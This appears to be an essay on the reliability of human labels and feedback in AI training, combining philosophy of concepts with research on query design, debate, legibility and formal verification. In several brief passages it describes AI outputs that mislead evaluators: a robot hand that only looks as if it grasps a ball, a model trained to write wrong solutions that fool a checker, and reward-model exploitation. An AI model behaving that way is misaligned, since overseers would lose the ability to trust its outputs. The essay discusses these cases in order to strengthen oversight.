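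Ben-Yami (2025) traces one of Waismann's key examples to Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had seen, and objects that Waismann does not clearly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The difference matters for labels because a closer look would help someone who cannot tell whether the cat next door is stuffed, but someone who already knows everything about the giant cat may still not know whether to call it a cat.

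### Labels as measurements

One response is that the concept determines a correct label in every case, and labellers are an imperfect means of finding it. The best examples are natural kinds, categories that science discovers. People talked about gold for centuries before anyone knew about atomic numbers. According to a view that Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke made popular, those people were already referring to the element, so a merchant who called pyrite gold was wrong even if the whole town agreed with him.

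Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, describes externalism, the broader position that a word's meaning depends on things outside the speaker's head, which may include the physical environment, the word's history, or its use by millions of other people. If externalism is true, labellers can use a concept competently without being able to recognise everything that falls under it. This explains why we defer to experts and how a unanimous panel can be mistaken.

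Philosophers called epistemicists extend this to vague words. They hold that some exact number of grains makes a heap of sand, although nobody can find out which number. On their view, the blend of a 5 and a 7 would have a correct label, which might be "neither". People's answers would then carry a definite number of bits of information about that label, but nobody could estimate the number because nobody could check the answers.

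The measurement view is more useful for some unfamiliar outputs. Suppose a model proposes two bridge designs unlike anything an engineer has seen, and the engineer has to say which is safer. One may collapse under a load that the other would bear, whatever the engineer thinks. The engineer's answer may be little better than a guess, but tests could improve it.

The view is harder to apply to "helpful" or "is a 5". Shapiro and Roberts note that classification depends on its purpose, since a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges. They also ask what it takes for a word to be meant to pick out a natural kind, and whose intention counts. Nothing in nature seems to separate helpful replies from unhelpful ones the way atomic number separates gold from pyrite.

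### Labels as the standard

Other concepts seem to depend on people's reactions. A joke that would never amuse anyone is not funny. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, and colour is a standard example. On one account, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal vision in normal light. One person could misjudge its colour in a dark kitchen, but people with normal vision who see it in daylight could not all be wrong.

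Handwritten digits fit this view well, because people use them to communicate. The blend would be a 7 if most readers, under suitable conditions, would call it a 7. Suppose a share q of them would do so, where q is a little over half. To have a 95% chance that a majority vote gives the same result, a team needs about

n = 0.68 / (q − ½)²

answers. That is about 70 answers if q is 60% and 6,800 if q is 51%. If readers would split exactly evenly, the blend has no correct label even on this view. The learning algorithms that bisect their way to a boundary head straight for these evenly balanced images.

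The view also needs an account of which conditions are suitable. People's labels for fooling images changed with the options they were given, and gamblers' preferences changed with the question they were asked. If all these conditions are suitable, the correct answer depends on which options and questions people are given. Long practice has settled what counts as normal light for judging colour, but there is no comparable standard for how long someone should study an output unlike anything they have seen, or what they should know about it first.

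Austin argues that even when the conditions are right, people can be unsure how something looks to them. Someone may not know whether a colour looks magenta or mauve, because describing an experience means saying that it is like earlier ones, and memory and recognition can fail. So if a rater's reaction does set the standard for which of two strange outputs is better, the rater could still misreport it.

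For preferences, the response view is plausible when the question is which reply is funnier or kinder, but not when it is which program works. A program that deletes the user's files is not good just because raters would approve of it after reading it for ten minutes.

### Labels as decisions

Shapiro and Roberts describe several options people had when it became unclear who counted as a "mother". A community can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Whatever people choose, they are not reporting a fact that the word's old meaning had already settled. If labels on strange inputs are like this, they can be sensible or foolish but not accurate or inaccurate, because there was no existing fact for them to match.

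Some labels can still be better than others. Wittgenstein imagines having to draw a sharp copy of a blurry picture. If the picture shows a red rectangle with fuzzy edges, several different sharp rectangles would be fair copies, but a circle would not. If the colours merge completely, a circle or a heart would do just as well as a rectangle. Similarly, 5 and 7 are both fair labels for a blend of the two digits and 3 is not, while for static any label is as good as another. Wittgenstein thought that people who look for definitions in ethics or aesthetics are like someone copying the completely merged picture. If he was right, "a better reply" will be hard to define exactly.

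If two labellers give the blend opposite labels, neither has made a mistake, but a classifier trained on both labels gets contradictory training data. A majority vote then sets one label for everyone to follow, but it does not correct anyone's errors.

The decision view also raises the question of who is entitled to decide. When a rater chooses between two outputs of a new kind, the choice helps set a policy for everyone who later uses the model. The rater may think they are only giving an opinion, and the standard preference formula treats the choice as a noisy measurement of a quality score that already existed.

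### Can people judge unusual cases?

Philosophers also collect labels on strange inputs. They describe an imaginary situation, ask whether it is a case of, for example, knowledge or permissible killing, and use the answer as evidence for a theory. Machery (2017), in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, calls this the method of cases and argues that philosophers should largely give it up.

Machery's evidence comes from experiments in which answers vary with things that should not matter. Judgements about who a name refers to differ between cultures, and judgements about whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save others depend on the order of the questions. He says the effects are rarely very large but can add up. He infers that most judgements about the cases studied so far are unreliable, and that judgements about other philosophical cases probably are too. He concludes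 that philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know it to be an exception.

Machery blames what he calls disturbing features of the cases, not a general inability to recognise knowledge or wrongdoing in daily life. The cases are unusual, their irrelevant details are hard to tell from the relevant ones, and they separate properties that normally go together. For instance, an answer can be fluent but false, and a blend of two digits can be readable but have no writer.

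He then presents a dilemma about what follows when two people disagree about a case. If they really disagree, and neither is better placed to judge, both should suspend judgement. If they only seem to disagree because they mean different things by "cause", then neither is wrong, but philosophers have no good reason to study one meaning and ignore the other. A team has the same problem when two annotators disagree about whether to label something "harmful". Averaging their scores makes some sense if they are estimating the same thing, but not if they are answering different questions.

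Cappelen replies that unusual cases can be easy to judge. Suppose a room contains two pink elephants, one orange one and one grey one, and seven more orange elephants walk in. Nobody has met an orange elephant, but anyone can work out that there are now eight orange ones. Machery had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that the elephants' colour was not relevant to the judgement, but in this version the judgement is about colour and is still easy.

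This shows that being unusual is not enough to make a case hard. Cappelen says the same argument works against the other disturbing features, but doesn't explain how. It is less convincing there, because an orange elephant has everything that normally makes something orange and, apart from its color, everything that normally makes something an elephant. A picture of one would be far from a network's training data but easy for a person to label. The blend of a 5 and a 7 is hard because the usual signs of the two digits conflict.

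Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, defend Gettier cases, which are named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. In one example, Paul's wife is late home, so he phones a hospital, which confirms that it has admitted someone with her name, and he concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is a different woman, but his wife happens to be in another hospital after a heart attack. Paul's belief is reasonable and true, but most people deny that he knows his wife is in hospital. Across 23 countries, between 70% and 90% of participants gave this answer.

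Hawke and Schoonen accept that agreement would not show accuracy if people were systematically wrong about knowledge. Like Machery, they also assume that people generally judge knowledge correctly in everyday situations, and they argue that Paul's situation is everyday enough. But they quote Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the method, as saying that extra caution may be needed for "far-out" scenarios. Their defence works by showing that a case is less strange than it looks, so it offers little support for judgements about cases that really are strange.

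The experimental evidence is also in dispute. Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* (2020) that people often feel torn about philosophical questions, but that the same tensions appear in different groups and situations. Stich and Machery call his account of this research seriously mistaken in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2023) and review studies that found differences between groups. Knobe answers in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that the differences in those studies are statistically significant but the overall patterns are remarkably similar. Both claims can be true, because even a small difference can be statistically significant in a large study.

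Stable answers can also contradict one another. Many people think that a careless driver who hits nobody deserves little blame, that an equally careless driver who kills a child deserves a lot, and that luck alone cannot change how much blame someone deserves. These three judgements cannot all be correct. This is a problem for the idea that people's responses determine the concept of blame, because the concept would then be contradictory.

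### Concepts that agree until someone stretches them

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have reached the same problem by thinking about training data. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) starts with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people are asked about positive emotions, and African countries when they are asked about meaning in their lives. The word "happiness" still means something, since everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

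Alexander suggests that people learn "happiness" from clear examples, which do not determine whether it means a good life overall or frequent good feelings. Two people can learn different concepts without noticing. Suppose one ranks countries by life ratings and the other by positive emotions, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.95. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the two people will agree on about 90% of randomly chosen pairs of countries. They will disagree on the rest, where one country has better ratings and the other has more positive emotion. Searching for extreme cases, as reinforcement learning does against a reward model, can lead to many such pairs.

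Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Rival moral theories all condemn stealing from the poor, but they recommend very different futures for someone with unlimited power. He compares them to train lines that share a track through the city and then separate. He adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it. Someone who thinks there are moral facts can aim for those instead. That person holds the measurement view, but still has to learn the facts from labellers whose judgements diverge.

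Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this kind of breakdown model splintering: a concept that works in one model of the world stops giving clear answers in a richer one. In an example he borrows, every "rube" is a smooth red cube that stays dark at night, and every "blegg" is a furry blue egg that glows. A learner could score objects for being rubes with

s = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark

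where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the four weights add up to 1. Every rube scores 1 and every blegg scores 0, whatever the weights are, so even a million labels on ordinary objects cannot determine them. A furry red cube that stays dark scores 1 − β, which could be anything.

Asking people about the furry cube would reveal β if they already had a view about how much smoothness matters. Armstrong distinguishes this case, where people have preferences but haven't expressed them in enough detail, from one where the preferences themselves are undefined. More feedback solves only the first problem. When preferences are undefined, someone has to find a reasonable way to extend them, which Armstrong calls "concept extrapolation".

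Armstrong argues that people extend concepts whenever they apply old moral rules to new situations, and that an AI system needs a good extension only to the cases it encounters, not to every possible world. When several natural extensions disagree, the system should act cautiously or ask for help. It is difficult to say which extensions are natural. The rule "count red objects, except for that one" also fits all the old labels, and Armstrong excludes such rules by appealing to simplicity, which he does not define precisely.

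An input can be unfamiliar to a model even when the concept still clearly applies to it. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may misclassify a white cat. A person can easily label the white cat correctly, and that label provides the information the classifier lacks.

John Wentworth calls his version the pointers problem. He argues that people's values are about things in their own model of the world, many of which they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether another person is happy. An AI system with a different model may have nothing that corresponds to those things. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who wants to please ghosts. Their labels for "pleases the ghosts" could be consistent, and a system could learn to predict them, even though ghosts don't exist.

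Ignoring the labels might be wrong, because the wish to please ancestral ghosts may also support someone's honesty or care for their family. Jozdien (2024), in *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, gives a similar example of an eighteenth-century altruist who asks if animals have souls while deciding whether to eat meat. "No" might be correct, but the altruist may really need to know whether animals can suffer. Finding out what they need to know takes a conversation about why they asked, and a label does not record that reason.

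### What evidence could separate the three views?

If labels are measurements, labellers should agree more as they get better information, even without talking to one another. People who disagree about a smeared digit, for example, should agree once they see a sharper scan. If people's responses determine the correct label, people should agree under suitable conditions, and learning how an image was made should not change their answers. If labels are decisions, people who discuss a case may settle on an answer, but separate groups could settle on different answers and keep them.

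A researcher could therefore give several isolated groups the same facts and plenty of time and see whether they reach the same answers. Baig and colleagues' experiment with research proposals came fairly close to this. After discussing the proposals in separate pairs, researchers agreed more with the other pair, which suggests that they were responding to something in the proposals and not only to their partners. But part of the increase came from counting only confident answers, and shared tastes could explain some of the agreement.

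Time to think may not be enough, because reflection adds no new facts. Machery also reports that prompting people to reflect rarely changes their judgements about philosophical cases. This does not favour any of the three views, because an answer that survives reflection could be correct or just a habit. Austin's discussion of tastes suggests when a closer look should help. Tasting a flavour again more carefully can help someone who thinks it might be pineapple, but someone who has never tasted anything remotely like it only gets more confused by trying to name it.

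Another test is what would make labellers change their answer. Suppose someone labels a blurry digit "5" and then learns that the writer meant a 7. If they withdraw the label, they were trying to report what the writer wrote. If they care only about how other people read the digit, they are treating people's responses as the standard. If they say somebody just has to pick, they see the label as a decision. Labellers may also give way to a majority out of politeness, so their reasons matter as well as their final answer.

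None of these tests can distinguish a question whose answer nobody can ever discover from a question that has no answer, because people would fail to converge in both cases. Philosophers care about this difference, but it doesn't matter to a developer, who can't use a correct label that no labeller can detect.

One choice between two outputs can also raise all three kinds of question. Suppose two replies advise someone about a situation nobody has faced before. Their medical claims are true or false whatever the rater thinks. Whether the replies sound kind depends on how people take them. Perhaps nobody has yet decided how much kindness to give up for frankness in such a situation. The rater gives a single answer, and the reward model gets no information about which of these questions it settled.

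## How can feedback be collected so that it stays informative?

If raters are guessing, collecting more of the same kind of answer helps little. A developer can instead change the question, the answers raters are allowed to give, or the help they get.

### Asking questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move. The robot shows the owner two movements and asks which is better. If the preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 would halve the possibilities. But the two movements look the same, so the owner can only guess.

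A popular method called volume removal leads to such questions. It picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses about what the person wants. With two options, this means maximising

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the learner's estimate of the probability that the person will choose the first option. The score is highest when p is ½, whatever the reason. Half of the hypotheses may predict each answer, or the person may be about to toss a coin. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options always gets the highest possible score.

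They propose choosing the question with the highest expected information gain instead:

gain = H(Y) − H(Y|ω)

This is the formula for the information in a label, except that ω, what the person wants, replaces the true value of the concept. The second term is high when the person answers unreliably. If the learner considers both answers equally likely, the gain is zero when the person can only guess and 0.53 bits when they pick their preferred option 90% of the time.

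Suppose the robot's movement loses one point of reward for every metre per second between its speed and the owner's favourite speed, and the owner chooses according to the standard preference formula. Asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second then gives the learner about 0.007 bits of information. Asking about 2 and 8 gives about 0.76 bits, although both answers are equally hard for the learner to predict.

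In four simulated tasks, programs that chose questions to maximise information gain learned preferences faster than those that used volume removal. The researchers also recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the program had learned from those questions.

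The learner can also use the method to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question has a drawback, such as taking up the person's time, the learner should stop once even the best question's drawback outweighs its expected gain.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation's accuracy depends on its model of the person. Their model predicts that people will guess when two options are about equally good, but not when they cannot read the options. If a learner scored one of two gibberish strings far above the other, the model would predict a confident answer and rate the question as easy.

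### Inventing behaviour that people can understand

A learner that invents its own questions needs some way to avoid such cases. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose a method called ReQueST. A program first learns from recordings how likely different behaviours are in some environment, such as a driving game. It then invents a behaviour τ, which is a sequence of situations and actions, by maximising

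J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how useful a label for behaviour τ would be, p(τ) is how likely the behaviour is according to the recordings, and λ sets how much likelihood matters. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The program then retrains its reward models on the labels and generates new behaviours.

ReQueST scores behaviours with four versions of J. One favours behaviours on which several reward models disagree, and the others favour those with a high predicted reward, those with a low predicted reward, and those unlike any the person has already labelled. The disagreement score is mathematically the same as information gain, with the reward models as the hypotheses. But the models can make confident but conflicting predictions about an image that no person could interpret. The score will then be high even though the person's answer would be a guess.

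The second term partly makes up for this, because people are more likely to understand realistic behaviour. For the disagreement questions about digits, the researchers set λ to 0.1. An image a million times less likely than another then had to have a J about 1.38 higher to be chosen over it, which is almost exactly the largest disagreement that four models can produce. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty, and Reddy and colleagues warn that the questions can then become incomprehensible.

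They tested different values of λ on three tasks.

| Task | Difference between training and test | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading digits | Trained on 5 to 9, tested on 0 to 4 | An intermediate λ |
| Reaching a goal in a square | Test starts beside a trap that is far from the training start | λ = 0 |
| Driving a racing car | None | Only behaviour that the learned model predicts |

The researchers had designed the second task so that λ = 0 should perform best, and they compared it only with the strictest setting. The pattern still makes sense, since unusual questions are most useful when the system will later be used in unusual situations. When the first two tasks were tested under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than asking about real examples, and sometimes did worse.

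Programs answered all of these questions in place of people. For the digits, a program labelled each invented image according to the most similar real ones. In the other tasks, a program applied the true reward rule. These programs can answer any question, however strange, so the experiment measured the benefit of strange questions but not the effect of confusing people. With people, the best λ for the digits would probably be higher. In the driving game, the invented behaviours were incomprehensible even at high values of λ, until the researchers made each one start from a real scene and restricted how it could continue.

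Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried the method with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The system had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and a program learned from their recordings to generate realistic videos of it. Contractors then spent ten hours watching short generated clips and drawing a curve for each one, rating how good every moment was.

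The system trained with ReQueST collected two of the three apples on average. An ordinary learning method collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced falls by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena. The remaining falls during training happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring.

The form of the feedback mattered too. When contractors labelled moments as good, neutral or unsafe instead of drawing curves, the system barely managed to collect one apple. Only about ten of the first 500 clips showed anyone eating an apple, so almost none of the labels were "good". A curve that rises as an apple gets closer gives some information about nearly every moment.

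All the clips came from running the learned model forwards, which is ReQueST's strictest setting. Rahtz and colleagues did not test how people handled less realistic clips. They also told the contractors to base the curves on the distance to the nearest apple, so the concept was clear. They stress that people need high-quality videos to give meaningful feedback, and that the method assumes people can recognise an unsafe situation.

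An invented question can be easy to answer even when it is unlike anything in the training data. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that watches someone arrange a few shapes once and tries to infer which relationships between them mattered. To test whether a triangle has to stay near a square, it moves the square away and asks if the result is still acceptable. This is easy to answer because anyone can see where the shapes are, even in an unusual arrangement. With both simulated users and people, the program learned the intended goals from fewer questions than earlier methods.

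### Letting people decline, and testing those who answer

People will sometimes be unable to answer even well-chosen questions, and letting them say so can make their feedback more informative. Suppose a labeller is right about 90% of the readable inputs, but half the inputs look like static and the labeller can only guess. The true answer is "yes" half the time, and the learner has no separate record of which inputs were readable. If the labeller has to answer every time, 70% of the labels are right and each carries about 0.12 bits of information. If the labeller can press "can't tell" for the static, the average rises to 0.27 bits per input, even though the labeller gives only half as many labels.

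People may press the button even when they have a weak signal. If they would have been right on 60% of the inputs they declined, forced answers would give 0.19 bits on average, still less than the 0.27 with the button. Asking for a best guess, with a box to tick marked "I am guessing", would give 0.28, because the learner could weigh the two kinds of answer differently. A learner can also use the gaps to find where people's knowledge ends, as in the theory of the consistently ignorant teacher.

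Bıyık and colleagues added an "about equal" button in their simulations, and it reduced wrong answers with both methods. Someone who presses this button is saying that the two options are similarly good, so a person comparing two replies they can't read needs a separate "can't tell" button.

Developers can test the remaining labels by repeating some questions, but this does not reveal a stable bias, as the chatbot ratings showed. Items with known answers can reveal one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) made such items in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by having a language model insert errors into good answers. In one example, the model removed the condition from a command that should delete inactive users' accounts, so the command deletes every account.

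The researchers checked 96 of the altered answers by hand. Of the answers to difficult technical questions, 92% were actually wrong, compared with 59% for creative writing. The technique is limited there because renaming a character doesn't make a story wrong. Annotators could also mark an item as unfamiliar, and in another check they did so for 16 of 110 technical answers. A forced choice would have made them guess on those.

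Twenty yes/no items with known answers are usually enough to tell someone who is guessing from someone who is 90% accurate. The guesser has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, while the accurate labeler has a 99% chance. Lower accuracy is harder to detect, and it takes about 150 items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing. The test items also need to be as hard to interpret as the ones being labeled. Someone who passes a test on ordinary photographs has shown that they were paying attention, but may still be guessing about images that look like static.

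For some outputs, the right answer becomes known later. A developer can record which of two programs a rater preferred, run both for a month and see which one fails. This tests the rater on the strange outputs themselves. It is slow, and it works only if the developer also tries some outputs that raters rejected, since otherwise nobody finds out which rejections were mistakes.

### Keeping the model near outputs people can judge

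A developer can also limit how strange a model's outputs become by penalizing drift from the starting model. The usual penalty is β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which plays the same role as the λ log p(τ) term that limits how strange ReQueST's questions become.

The penalty limits the average drift, which is the mean of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the trained model's replies, so individual replies can drift more. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's replies is unreadable. Then at most about 1% of the trained model's replies can be unreadable if the average drift is 0.1, about 10% if it is 1, and about 76% if it is 10. The model would reach these limits only if all of its drift came from writing unreadable replies more often, but a flawed reward model could push it in that direction.

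The penalty also does not distinguish good unlikely outputs from bad ones. If the starting model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, the penalty is as large for a correct solution as for equally rare gibberish. Fluent but wrong answers may receive very little penalty, because the starting model already writes fluently. The penalty therefore helps more with keeping outputs readable than with keeping them checkable.

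Developers can allow more drift if they keep collecting labels as the model changes. ReQueST's high-reward questions are useful for this because they show people what the current reward model overrates. In the task with the square, the early reward model had learned that positions improved towards the upper right, so it wrongly predicted that the far corner, beyond the goal, was better still. ReQueST showed the corner to the simulated user, whose label corrected the mistake.

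With text, a developer could pair each of the strange strings that currently score highest with an ordinary reply, to give raters a comparison they can judge.

### Helping the evaluator

Evaluators may need help with answers that they can read but not easily check. One option is a debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person judges between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges were not given. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. A debater can strengthen its case by pointing out its opponent's false arguments, whereas the single persuasive model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment had no opponent. However, Khan and colleagues' judges could see which of the debaters' quotations from the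 story were genuine, and many real questions do not allow such a check.

Another approach is to train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems to train a small model to recognise correct solutions and a larger one to write correct solutions that the small model accepted. They also trained the larger model to write wrong solutions that would fool the small one, to give the small model harder practice. As training went on, people with limited time judged the solutions written to be correct more accurately, and those written to deceive less accurately. Training only for correct answers could make solutions harder to follow. The method needs problems with known answers, at least for training, and the results come from mathematics that people can already do.

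Help from AI is also limited because models fix fewer errors when no user tells them what is wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models a flawed answer and asked for a better one, sometimes including a user's comment about what was wrong. With comments, a large model fixed 96% of the planted errors instead of 86%, and a small model fixed 78% instead of 43%.

A stronger model, acting as judge, then compared the answers written with and without the comment, but did not see the comment itself. When only the answer written with the comment had fixed the planted error, the judge preferred it in 81% of cases for the small model but only 55% for the large one. In real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. These are weaker evidence because a separate AI verdict determined which answers counted as fixed, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 on real conversations, compared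 with 0.81 on the planted errors (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The large model was also worse at judging errors that it could not fix without a comment. It picked the small model's corrected answer 72% of the time for those errors, compared with 88% for errors it could fix alone. An AI assistant may therefore miss the same problems as the model it is helping to check. The user's comments were valuable because they contained information that the models had not worked out, and a choice between two answers would not have captured it. When an evaluator has found a problem, developers can learn more by asking what it is.

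### Working out what the evaluator believed

When a developer knows, or can guess, how an evaluator was misled, the evaluator's feedback can still be informative. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had succeeded and approved. Their approval isn't evidence that holding a hand in front of a ball is good, but if the learning algorithm is given what they believed, it can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

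In their theory, the value of an output is a sum over features, such as whether a program works or contains a security hole:

true value = Σ fᵢRᵢ and evaluator's score = Σ bᵢRᵢ

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, bᵢ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and Rᵢ is how much the evaluator values it. The learner is given the fs, the bs and the scores, and has to find the Rs.

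Suppose a working program is worth 2 points and a security hole −5. An evaluator who misses the hole in a working program scores it 2. If evaluators never notice holes, the value of a hole never affects a score, so the learner could just as well conclude that people like holes. But if an evaluator notices a hole in another working program and scores it −3, the learner can subtract the 2 points for a working program and infer that a hole is worth −5. It can then work out that the first program was worth −3, although the evaluator scored it 2.

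People therefore do not need to judge every output correctly, but they must be able to see each kind of fault in at least some outputs. The theory also requires enough variety for the learner to separate the features. If people noticed security holes only in slow programs, their feedback would not show whether they disliked the holes or the slowness.

In earlier work on partial observation, Lang and colleagues modelled people's beliefs as probabilities over everything that might have happened, which would be impractical to write down. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representation of an output as the output's list of features. A second version of the model, instructed to think like a typical evaluator or taken from an earlier stage of training, would represent what people believe. The learner would use the second version's features to find the values that best explain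 people's scores, then apply those values to the first version's features.

They have not tested this, and they call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part. A model can predict what a person would say without representing the output as the person does. The approach also assumes that people have a fixed value for every feature, which may not be true for a new kind of output. If someone was only guessing, they had no belief to correct for.

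### Replacing the label with a check

In February 2025, Lang and Forré gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of something evaluators may be unable to judge. They wrote that only a vastly superhuman model could tell whether it was true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, about 17 million lines of code long, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months, so asking people which of two such proofs looked better would have been pointless.

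Nobody had to judge the proof that way, because it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Within a day, several independent programs had accepted the whole proof. Rubinstein (2026), who ran such checks, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

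The computer checked millions of lines of code that people could not read, and established that they prove a formal statement. People still had to judge whether that short, readable statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement in Lean's shared library, Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis, written for the library before this proof existed. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly the library's version.

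People can misjudge what code proves even when the code is flawless. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about interpreting such code, warns readers to run further tests if an AI system wrote it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the code had passed could have wrongly concluded that it proved the conjecture.

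Checks outside mathematics usually cover only part of what people want, as the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task did. A fuller set of tests would have been better, but someone would still have had to decide what the program should do in each case.

A developer can separate the parts of a chatbot's reply that can be checked from those that can't, even though no one has a formal definition of "a helpful answer" to compare the whole reply with. If a reply gives medical advice, software can compare the stated dose with a reference table and rerun any calculations. The rater can then answer a narrower question, such as whether the reply is kind, without guessing whether the dose is safe.
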